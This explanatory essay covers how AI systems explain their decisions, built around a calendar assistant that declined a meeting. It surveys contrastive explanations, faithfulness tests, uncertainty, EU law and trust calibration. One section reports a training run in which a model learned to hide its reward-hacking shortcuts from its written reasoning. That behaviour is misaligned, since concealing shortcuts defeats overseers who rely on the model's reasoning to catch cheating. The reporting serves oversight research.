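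If the calendar assistant works this way, its full explanation might read: "I declined because you want me to answer your invitations, this one was for 9:30, I believe you avoid morning meetings, I put the chance that you would decline at 71%, I can act alone above 70%, and I'd rather not interrupt you when I can settle something myself." All of this might be true, but she probably wanted only one part of it.

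### Why this and not that

Tim Miller argued in a 2019 survey, *Explanation in artificial intelligence*, that people rarely want every cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't say what the other thing is. A good answer therefore gives the causes that made the difference. It is shorter than a full list and addresses what puzzled the person.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The action the system took is the "fact", and the alternative the user has in mind is the "foil". The program stores its goals as a tree, with different ways of achieving a goal as branches. It finds the point where the paths to the fact and the foil separate, and leaves the goals and conditions above that point out of the explanation because they apply equally to both. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier steps,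 on the assumption that the user would have asked about an earlier step if it had been surprising.

In the coffee example, suppose the agent fetched its own staff card and went to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had a card of its own;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
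- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the program didn't borrow a colleague's card, the explanation keeps only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own. If she doesn't name an alternative, the program works out which other actions it could have taken instead and keeps every reason that matters for at least one of them. Winikoff tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Beyond ten parts, full explanations could keep growing while the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

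The declined meeting shows why the choice of foil matters:

- "Why didn't you accept?" "Because I believe you avoid morning meetings. You declined 9 of the last 12."
- "Why didn't you ask me first?" "Because I put the chance that you would decline at 71%, and I only ask when it's 70% or lower."

The two answers could lead her to correct the assistant in different ways. After the first, she might tell the assistant that mornings are fine. After the second, she might raise the threshold, especially once she sees that the assistant passed the threshold for acting alone by one percentage point. Someone who received only the first answer might never learn that there was a threshold.

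### Pancakes and drones

Winikoff also tested contrastive explanations on people. He surveyed 161 people online and kept 104 after removing those who failed attention checks or rated trust inconsistently. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none, with about 35 people in each. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for all six scenarios.

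| What the system did | Contrastive reason | Which version people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Took the ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer, holding supplies that were still undelivered | No clear preference |
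| Flew towards the depot | It was not at the depot and had no supplies | No clear preference |

"Because I have a spatula" explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air. Most readers were probably wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment, but only the full version included the reason, which was that the first side was ready. The drone explained why it flew to the charging station instead of charging on the spot, but left out its low battery. In both failures, the program chose a foil, or contrasting alternative, that few people would have had in mind. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves. An assistant could do this with two buttons beside each refusal, "Why not accept?" and "Why not ask me?"

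People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. The contrastive group was also more confident that the robot had done the right thing in the first two scenarios. They said they understood the system better in only one scenario out of six, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.04). The two groups didn't differ in how they rated the quality of the explanations or the amount of detail.

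Trust in the third group, which saw no explanation, fell between the other two, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ reliably from either. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who had seen a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had seen none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

The wording may have contributed too. In the last two scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation described its task as guiding a rescuer. Participants who noticed this had a good reason to trust it less. The systems were also imaginary and always behaved sensibly, so higher trust was appropriate. The study therefore can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a system's mistakes.

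### Accounts that a model writes as it works

An assistant built on a language model usually has no goal tree to consult. But it produces text as it works, including its chain of thought, and an interface can show this text to the user as a running account.

Users can learn what an agent is doing from such text without extra machinery, but there is a lot of it. Agents may now run for hours or days, and Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* that the text agents leave behind is long, messy and not meant for human readers. Gao and colleagues built a tool that labels each passage with one of 10 kinds of action, such as planning, retrieving or evaluating, and divides these into finer types. The tool then splits the trace into stretches and summarises each one. In one trace of an agent repairing software, the three moments that stood out were when the agent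 confirmed the bug, tried a different approach and then found the cause, and a user could follow a summary at that level.

The tool divides each turn of the trace into an observation, a thought and an action. For a user who wants to know why something happened, these differ a great deal as evidence. "Sent refusal at 10:14" is a record of an action, and she can compare it with her sent mail. "She seems to dislike early meetings, so I should decline" is something the model wrote. It may describe what led to the refusal, or it may be text that sounded right in that place. Labelling it "reasoning" doesn't settle which. (Records can contain errors as well, which makes checking a long task hard in its own way.)

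Montese raises the same doubt about BDI explanations. She argues that training language models to predict the next word limits how reliably one can trace how their inputs cause their outputs. Explanations based on an agent's goals may therefore be less reliable when the agent contains a language model. She leaves open whether a reliable explanation is always possible.

### Rationales composed afterwards

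The third method doesn't require the system to have an account of its own. *Rationalization*, a 2017 paper, defines AI rationalization as explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". It used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river.

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce such explanations from human examples. They had 60 participants play Frogger and say aloud why they made each move. As *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes, speech recognition turned their words into text, and the players then stepped through their moves and corrected the wording. This produced more than 2,000 moves with a human explanation attached. The network learned to translate the state of the game and the move into a sentence, much as a translation program turns French into English.

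To evaluate the sentences, Ehsan and colleagues showed people videos of a single move with three rationales. The network generated one, three researchers had chosen another as the best human explanation of that move, and the third was a random human explanation from the collection. Participants rated how human each rationale sounded, whether it justified the move, and whether it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

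Comparison with the random rationale shows whether the network's sentence fits this move in particular or would suit any move. But none of the ratings could show whether a rationale was faithful. Human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no agent's computation for a rationale to match. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the Frogger research mainly measured how well people felt they understood. It instead measured whether rationales improved people's performance at a task.

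Claude probably learned its schoolbook account of addition in a similar way, from explanations that people had written. Such a rationale can help an onlooker see how a move fits the situation, but it is a poor guide for someone who wants to change what the system does next.

An explanation composed afterwards can also start from the system's own behaviour. Montese uses a method that records, over many observations, how often an agent takes each action in each situation. Someone first lists the goals the agent might have. The strength of the agent's intention to reach a goal is the total probability of all the paths that lead there from its current situation.

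Suppose the calendar assistant declines 60% of early invitations immediately and asks its user about the other 40%, and she tells it to decline half of those. The probability that an early invitation is declined is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the probability for afternoon invitations is 0.1, an observer has grounds for saying that the assistant aims to keep mornings free.

The 0.8 figure reflects both the assistant's choices and its user's. Montese is working on a way to separate them by also calculating the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to serve that goal. Here that value would be 1, since the assistant could always decline. The method needs no access to the system's internals, but someone has to think of the right goals. If the system is learning, older observations may also describe a version that no longer exists.

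### Changing a factor and reading the account

When a model explains its own behaviour, the basic test of faithfulness is to change one factor in the situation and see whether the behaviour and the explanation change. If the behaviour changes but the explanation doesn't mention that factor, the explanation has left out something that affected the behaviour.

Suppose the assistant's developers run the 9:30 invitation in preview mode 20 times with the colleague as the sender and 20 times with the user's manager as the sender. The assistant declines 18 of the colleague's invitations and 3 of the manager's, each time explaining that the user avoids morning meetings. Changing the sender cuts the refusal rate from 90% to 15%, yet the explanation leaves out the sender. The meeting time may still have played a part, but the explanation is misleading as a full account of the refusals. A user who relied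 on it would wrongly expect the assistant to decline her manager's morning invitations as often as her colleague's.

Deleting the stored note about mornings tests whether a reason the assistant gave affected its behaviour, and changing the sender tests for a reason it didn't give. Researchers often look for unstated reasons by adding a hint to the answer of a multiple-choice question, as Denamganaï did when testing descriptions of activations. They know whether the hint changed the answer, so they can check whether the explanation includes the hint as a reason.

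The test finds only omissions that somebody thought to look for, and a calendar invitation has many features to check. It can also miss a factor that mattered if another factor alone would have led to the same decision. For example, if the assistant declines all early meetings and all invitations from this colleague, moving the meeting to the afternoon won't change its decision.

An explanation can also mention every relevant factor and still be wrong about how the system used them. When Claude explained how it had added two numbers, both numbers affected its answer and both appeared in its explanation. The explanation would have passed this test even though it described a method the network hadn't used.

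Researchers have also used the same idea to produce explanations. McGuinness and colleagues describe a 1994 program by Johnson that reconstructed the situation in which an agent had made a decision, then varied the details to find which had been critical. A current assistant could answer "Why not accept?" by rerunning the invitation with a later time, a different sender or a shorter meeting, and reporting which change led it to accept. That answer rests on what the assistant does rather than on the model's account of itself. The method takes extra computation, and explaining an old decision requires a saved copy of the assistant as it was at the time.

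### When training penalises the reasoning

A model's written account can become more or less faithful during training, as Google found while developing its Gemini models. Models in training sometimes earn a high score by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

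Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those signs are a good measure of the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating slightly less often, when it was cheating about a quarter more.

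In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run outside any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The direction of the change is easy to understand, however, because a model that loses points for writing about a shortcut can avoid the loss by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

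Ordinary users could apply similar pressure without knowing it. Suppose an assistant shows its reasoning, people give a thumbs-down to reasoning they find rude or worrying, and the provider trains the model on those ratings. The training would then reward pleasant accounts such as "I'm protecting her focus time" over less pleasant ones such as "I'm not sure she would want this, but asking takes longer", whether or not the assistant's decisions improved. Providers need not wait for a study to show this before guarding against it, since keeping ratings of the reasoning out of training has few drawbacks.

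Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control their chain of thought, which was created after the model's release. A model with this ability won't necessarily use it to hide anything, but the ability makes the text weaker evidence when the model has a reason to leave something out.

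### Predicting the next refusal

According to the same figures from Google, the model mentioned nearly nine out of ten of its shortcuts before the penalty took effect. A user or monitor who read its reasoning would have learned about most of them without extra work.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's explanations helped other models predict its answers, which supports the same conclusion. People might gain less from such explanations than those models did, because they read more slowly and may give too much weight to an explanation that sounds sensible. But they might gain more when they know things no outside model would, as a calendar user does about her own meetings.

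An explanation can help a user predict what a system will do without fully saying why the system does it. For example, a scheduling assistant might tell a user "you avoid morning meetings". This could help her predict its response to nearly all early invitations, but it leaves out that the assistant responds differently when the sender is her manager. Her predictions would improve on average, but they could be wrong in the few cases where she might care most.

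The calendar user can test the assistant's reason without access to the model. She writes down what the reason implies the assistant will do with the next few invitations, then compares this with what it does. If it declines the early ones and accepts the one at four o'clock, the reason is useful to her even if it is incomplete. If it then accepts her manager's invitation for 8:30, she has found a case the reason doesn't cover and can ask, "Why didn't you decline this one?"

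## What an explanation must contain

The answer to "Why didn't you decline this one?" is useful to the calendar user only if it helps her decide what to do next. She might correct a fact, change a setting, write to her colleague, or conclude that the assistant was right and do nothing. Each of these requires different information, so an accurate explanation can still fail to help her decide.

### From information to action

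Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about what they would do with the information an AI system gave them. The doctors imagined a system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers one that places students in courses. They looked at a mock screen with buttons that did nothing, and thought aloud about how they would reach a decision. From these interviews the researchers drew up a catalogue of 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action. Five of the 12 matter most for the calendar assistant:

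| Information | What participants would do with it | The calendar user's version |
|---|---|---|
| How a person's data led to the result | Compare the result with what they know, consult a colleague | "You turned down 9 of 12 morning invitations." |
| What different data would have led to | Work out the possible outcomes, change a decision | "I would have accepted 2 p.m." |
| Where the system's data come from | Set their expectations, decide whether to use the system | "I read your calendar and your invitations." |
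| What the designers assumed | Decide whether to use the system | "I count a meeting you moved as one you turned down." |
| Where to get help, and what happens then | Contact somebody | "You can still offer him 9:30." |

Half of the 60 actions are mental, such as comparing the output with other knowledge. Mental actions came up 2,190 times, compared with 270 times for actions outside the system, such as phoning a pharmacist, and 200 for actions within it, such as correcting an entry. One doctor said that knowing which variables the model used would make them trust it more, while acknowledging that this was "not an active verb."

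A company that measures its explanations by counting clicks would miss most of this. The proportions depend heavily on the method, though, because people who think aloud in front of a screen that doesn't respond will mostly report thoughts. The catalogue is more useful as a checklist. For each sentence in an explanation, a designer can ask what users are supposed to do with it, then watch whether they do it.

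### Where the information came from

Like CALO's users, the doctors and teachers wanted to know where a system got its information and how it reached its answer. The information they mentioned most often came from outside sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards, which they could compare with the system's output.

Provenance also helps a user tell an error in the data from an error in the reasoning. Suppose two of the calendar user's nine refusals are duplicates. The true record is then 7 refusals in 10 invitations, and the estimate falls from 0.71 to (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.67. This is below the 0.7 threshold at which the assistant acts alone, so it would have asked her first. She can fix the error by deleting the duplicates.

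If she turned those meetings down because of her physiotherapy, the record is right and only the inference is wrong, so she has nothing to delete. She can tell the assistant that mornings are fine, which removes this conclusion, but next month it may decide that she dislikes Friday lunches because she spent four of them at the dentist. Only the developers can change how it draws conclusions from refusals, and the most useful thing she can do is report the problem. (An assistant built on a language model might do better if she told it about the physiotherapy, because it could take her reason into account.)

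A user needs to see the evidence and the conclusion as separate statements to tell whether the evidence is wrong or the system has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. "You avoid morning meetings" states a conclusion without the evidence for it, while a list of sources like ChatGPT's shows only the evidence.

### How sure the system is

The assistant could express its doubt with a number ("71%"), a hedge ("I think"), or a reason ("I'm unsure because the three morning meetings you accepted were all with clients").

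A number is precise, and the calendar user can compare 71% with the 70% threshold, but she also has to know what the percentage measures. One of the teachers interviewed by Mansi and colleagues guessed that 95% accuracy was good, then wondered what happens to the other 5%. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 179 students on online degree programmes to rate the importance of 12 features of AI systems that make recommendations. A percentage showing how well a result applies to them had a median rating of 4 out of 5, and only an explanation of the criteria behind the result had a median of 5.

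Language models usually express doubt by hedging. Researchers can also calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, but users normally see only its words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this confidence information is lost when people read only the words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

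The researchers compared people's confidence with the models' in two ways. The first, calibration error, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Suppose someone rates 60 answers at 90%, of which 36 are right, and 40 answers at 50%, of which 20 are right. Their confidence is 30 points too high for the first group and right for the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18. The second measure, discrimination, is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would score 0.5.

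People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed very little of it.

The calibration result probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Anyone who reasonably expected a chatbot to be right more often would look overconfident. This objection doesn't affect the discrimination result, which depends only on how people ranked the answers. All three models are old, and newer ones may express uncertainty better.

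In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", at three different lengths. The hedges worked, in that people's confidence rose and fell with the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence.)

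Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that hedges accurately by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed. However, people who also had to answer the exam questions did no better, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

The calendar user knows enough to resolve the assistant's doubt if it tells her where the doubt comes from, rather than only saying "71%" or "I think". For example, once she hears that the meetings she accepted were all with clients, she can confirm that clients are an exception.

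Researchers have begun to generate explanations of this kind for automated fact-checking. Sun's thesis includes a method, developed with Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, that explains in ordinary language why a fact-checking model is uncertain. It is one of two methods in the thesis that use highlights, which mark the parts of the input that most affected the model's answer, to try to make written explanations faithful. Some highlights mark pairs of words, such as a name in the claim and the same name in the evidence, because neither word explains the result alone. If two sources disagree about a claim, an explanation that points to the conflicting passages lets the reader compare them and decide which to believe.

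The reason an assistant gives for being uncertain can be unfaithful (not the actual cause), like any other reason it gives. If an assistant says its estimate is uncertain because of client meetings, the estimate should become more certain when developers remove those meetings from the record.

### A way to act

The doctors and teachers wanted to know how to report an error and what would happen after they did. One teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct a prediction, because the students would be in the wrong classes by then. One doctor wanted a reply to medical questions within 20 minutes. CALO's users similarly felt that the program ignored their input. Drzyzga's students gave a median rating of 4 to changing a result, adding information the system lacks, and returning to the original settings.

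If the calendar assistant's message offers only a thumbs-down button, the assistant has to guess whether the user is correcting the record, rejecting the conclusion or asking for a higher threshold. A confirmation such as "From now on I'll ask before I decline a morning meeting" would show her what changed, and she could hold the assistant to it. The message should also make clear that no button can undo the refusal, because her colleague has already read it and may have booked something else.

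### What the system doesn't know

Users often assume that a system knows more than it does. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people with no background in computer science a program that recommended songs, along with paper sheets explaining its choices. One sheet listed every property of a song that the program could use, such as tempo and loudness. Every participant still assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One participant read the sheet several times and then asked whether the computer had access to the lyrics.

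A full list of inputs is therefore not enough. An explanation would probably help more if it mentioned the particular thing that users are likely to get wrong. The calendar user might well assume that the assistant knew about her physiotherapy, so "I don't know why you turned those meetings down" would be more useful than a list of everything it reads.

It is harder to choose which assumptions to mention, because a system makes so many. The doctors and teachers disagreed about how much assumptions matter, and one doctor said that even a wrong assumption was harmless if the system still gave the right answer. This suggests that an explanation should mention an assumption if dropping it would change the result. The assistant counts as refusals three meetings that the user moved and one invitation that she let lapse. Without those four, the record is 5 refusals in 8 invitations and the estimate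 is (5 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.60, so the assistant would have asked her. The explanation should therefore tell her about that assumption, but it need not say that the assistant treats all twelve invitations as equally informative, unless that also changed the decision.

### Soundness and completeness

The song study was mainly about how much an explanation should include. Kulesza and colleagues borrowed the terms "sound" and "complete" from formal logic. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it describes the whole system. A single message can't do that, so for the calendar assistant "complete" has to mean that the message includes everything relevant to the user's question.

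An explanation can be sound or complete without being both. "I declined because it was a morning meeting" is sound but incomplete if the assistant would have accepted the same invitation from the user's manager. An explanation that covers every factor but gives a simpler rule than the real one is complete but unsound.

The song program worked in two stages. Each participant named five artists, and the program found 15 people with similar taste among about 200,000 users of a music service. It picked 20 more artists from what those people played. Then 100 decision trees, each a short series of tests on properties such as loudness, voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like. The researchers made the explanations less sound by replacing the 100 trees with a simpler imitation, and less complete by leaving things out. Each version went to four or five people:

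| Soundness | Completeness | What the sheets showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Some of the real trees, all 15 similar listeners, an overview of the method, a certainty score | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
| High | Low | Some of the real trees, five similar listeners | Scores among the worst |
| Medium | Medium | One tree imitating the 100, ten similar listeners, a certainty score | Most scores near the bottom |
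| Low | High | A single test imitating the 100, all 15 similar listeners, an overview, a certainty score | Second-best average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust in the explanations |

People who got the fullest version understood the program best and mostly trusted its explanations, although the researchers had expected that version to overwhelm people and the medium one to be the best compromise. People who got the version with high soundness but low completeness spent their time puzzling over the trees, with no overview to fit them into. Those who got the least sound version thought the explanations were well worth the effort but noticed that something was wrong. One couldn't understand why the program kept coming back to loudness. Only two people mentioned the certainty scores, once each.

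With so few people in each group, one unusually quick or slow participant could change the results. The score for understanding also favoured people who had more material to talk about, because it was the number of correct statements they made about the program minus the number of incorrect ones. The finding about trust seems more reliable, because the single-test explanation was false and its readers doubted it.

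Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users won't put up with a full explanation, designers should give up some soundness before they give up completeness. That may be reasonable for song recommendations, where the worst result is a song the user doesn't enjoy. It is riskier for an assistant that acts on users' behalf, because they rely on the stated reason to decide what to correct, and a false reason leads them to change the wrong setting.

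### Simple wording and the feeling of understanding

People tend to prefer short explanations, but they don't necessarily understand more from them. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people read about the data behind a tool that recommends property. They got a summary or a detailed account, either all at once or in steps, and then wrote a critique of the tool. People found the summaries more comfortable but didn't evaluate the tool any better with them. The best critiques came from people who read the detailed account in steps, and they reported about as much mental effort as those who read a summary. The groups were small, however.

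A very short text can take more attention than a longer one. The 2026 study *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* tracked people's eyes as they read news articles with labels disclosing the use of AI. One-line labels led to longer fixations and more eye movements, while detailed labels added no burden. Interviews suggested that the short labels left readers wondering what the AI had done. Readers' ratings of their mental effort didn't differ, so the extra attention was modest.

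These experiments varied how much text people read, and none simplified the wording while keeping the content fixed, so they can't show whether plain wording alone improves understanding. Wording and content are still worth considering separately when writing a message. "The estimated decline probability exceeded the autonomy threshold" and "I was sure enough to decline without asking you" make the same claim, and the second is easier to read. "You don't like mornings" is easier still, but it makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

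The first sentence of an explanation matters most. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports an observation that tired users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". It recommends putting the core information first and letting people open further layers, which fits the results of the property experiment.

### Three versions of one message

The calendar assistant could report Thursday's refusal like this:

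> I declined a meeting on Thursday because it didn't suit your preferences.

This is true and easy to read, but it leaves out too much: which meeting and which preference it refers to, the evidence, how uncertain the assistant is, and any way to respond. "Your preferences" also suggests that she stated one. She will probably move on if she trusts the assistant, but otherwise she will have to search her mail.

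It could also report everything it recorded:

> At 8:52 the system received an invitation from an internal sender to a 30-minute meeting starting at 9:30, in the category "before noon". Of 12 matching invitations, the user had declined 5, moved 3, let 1 lapse and accepted 3. With a uniform prior, the expected rate at which the user does not accept such invitations as sent was (9 + 1)/(12 + 2) = 0.714, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.91. The threshold for acting without asking the user was 0.70. The system could accept, ask or decline. It chose to decline and sent reply template 2 at 10:14.

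This version has too much detail for her, though every item is true and would be useful to a developer. It still doesn't include a plain statement that the assistant was guessing about her and doesn't know why she turned the meetings down, or anything she can do in response. She could easily miss the fact that might interest her most, that 0.714 is barely above 0.70. If length impresses her as it did the readers of the chatbots' answers, she may also be more confident than an interval of 0.46 to 0.91 justifies.

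An adequate version might read:

> I declined your colleague's invitation for 9:30 on Thursday. You never told me that you avoid mornings. I guessed it because you declined, moved or ignored 9 of your last 12 morning invitations, and I don't know why you did. I was only just sure enough to act without asking.
>
> *See the 12 invitations · Read my reply to him · Offer him 9:30 after all · Mornings are fine · Ask me first next time*

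The first sentence says what happened, in case she reads no further. The next two separate the evidence from the conclusion, and "declined, moved or ignored" reveals the assumption that determined the outcome. "Only just sure enough" is more informative than "71%" because it compares the assistant's confidence with the threshold. The links also let her choose which contrast she wants explained, why the assistant didn't accept or why it didn't ask.

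This version leaves out the formula, the interval and the exact figures, which could go behind the first link. It also omits who sent the invitation. If the developers found in testing that the assistant treats her manager's invitations differently, the message would need another clause, such as "I would have asked if it had come from your manager".

### What EU law requires

European law already requires explanations for some automated decisions. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The information it gave her, including her score,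 showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. She couldn't tell whether the agency had wrong data about her, had reasoned badly from the right data, or had described some other calculation.

The case arose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the law in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so the court would presumably reject the second version of the calendar message as well as the first.

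The judgment gives two purposes for the right of access, which correspond to the two kinds of error. People must be able to check whether their data are correct, so that they can have the data corrected or erased. They must also be able to contest the decision itself, which they can't do without knowing the reasons for it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

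Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. This duty applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the systems concerned, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. The list includes systems for hiring, assessing credit and admitting students. Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity.

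Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed other duties, but the list of changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* doesn't include Article 86. However, the amended *Article 113* delays until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk. Until then, an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system and so nothing to explain. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that the date for Article 86 hasn't changed.

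Neither right to an explanation is likely to cover one declined meeting, because the effect is too small and Annex III doesn't list calendar assistants. The user could still use her general right to see and correct personal data to check the record of her refusals. She would have a stronger claim to an explanation if her employer used the belief about mornings to assign shifts and she lost pay as a result. Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, so the employer could then owe her an explanation under Article 86, and under the GDPR too if no human took part in the decision.

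## Whether explanations make trust more accurate

A clear message about the declined meeting would probably make the calendar user trust her assistant more. That helps her only if the assistant is reliable, and she also needs to know when to overrule it. Researchers have tested many times whether explanations help people know when to overrule a system, with mostly disappointing results.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

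Trust is an attitude. The calendar user trusts her assistant to the extent that she expects it to answer invitations as she would want, although she can't be certain it will. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting a reply go out unread. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from research on how people work with machines, and repeats that field's warning not to treat dependence on a system as a sign that it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant, and depends on how often it is right and about what.

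Reliance doesn't always come from trust. A busy user may let the assistant act even though she has doubts about it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, add that people may follow a wrong recommendation by mistake or because they don't want responsibility for the decision.

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. If the assistant handles team meetings well and client meetings badly, its user should check only its replies about client meetings. Trusting it moderately with both would match its average accuracy but wouldn't help her decide which replies to check.

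Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses "overreliance" more broadly, for relying on language models beyond what their abilities justify. That would include a user who leaves client meetings to the assistant without any harm resulting. Experiments usually count only the wrong outputs that people accept, because these are easier to measure.

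### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose the assistant shows its user each reply before sending it, and she either approves it or writes her own. Out of 100 replies, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With invented numbers, two kinds of explanation might change her decisions like this:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right replies she approves | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
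| Wrong replies she approves | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Total approved | 72 | 84 | 72 |
| Good decisions (right replies approved, wrong ones rejected) | 76 | 72 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation leads her to approve more replies, but most of the extra ones are wrong, so she makes fewer good decisions. She approves the same number of replies with the informative explanation as she did with no explanation, but more of them are correct. A company that measured only approvals would choose the persuasive explanation.

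Overall accuracy can mislead too. If an explanation simply made her approve ten percentage points more of everything, she would approve 72 right replies and 10 wrong ones. Her correct decisions would rise from 76 to 82, although she had become no better at telling right replies from wrong ones. This happens whenever the system is right more than half the time. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

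### The argument from explanation to trust

The usual argument that explanations calibrate trust has four steps:

1. Users lack information about the system.
2. Explanations supply it.
3. Users can use this information to tell good outputs from bad ones.
4. Their trust therefore comes to match the system's reliability.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe the hope that a nonsensical explanation will warn people about a bad recommendation. The overview *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the claim that explanations make trust more accurate among the field's false assumptions. It cites a study in which people dealt best with wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

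In early studies, people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained itself, and for some years this seemed to support the argument. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of these studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. In a task like that, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy.

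Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer were right 88% of the time.

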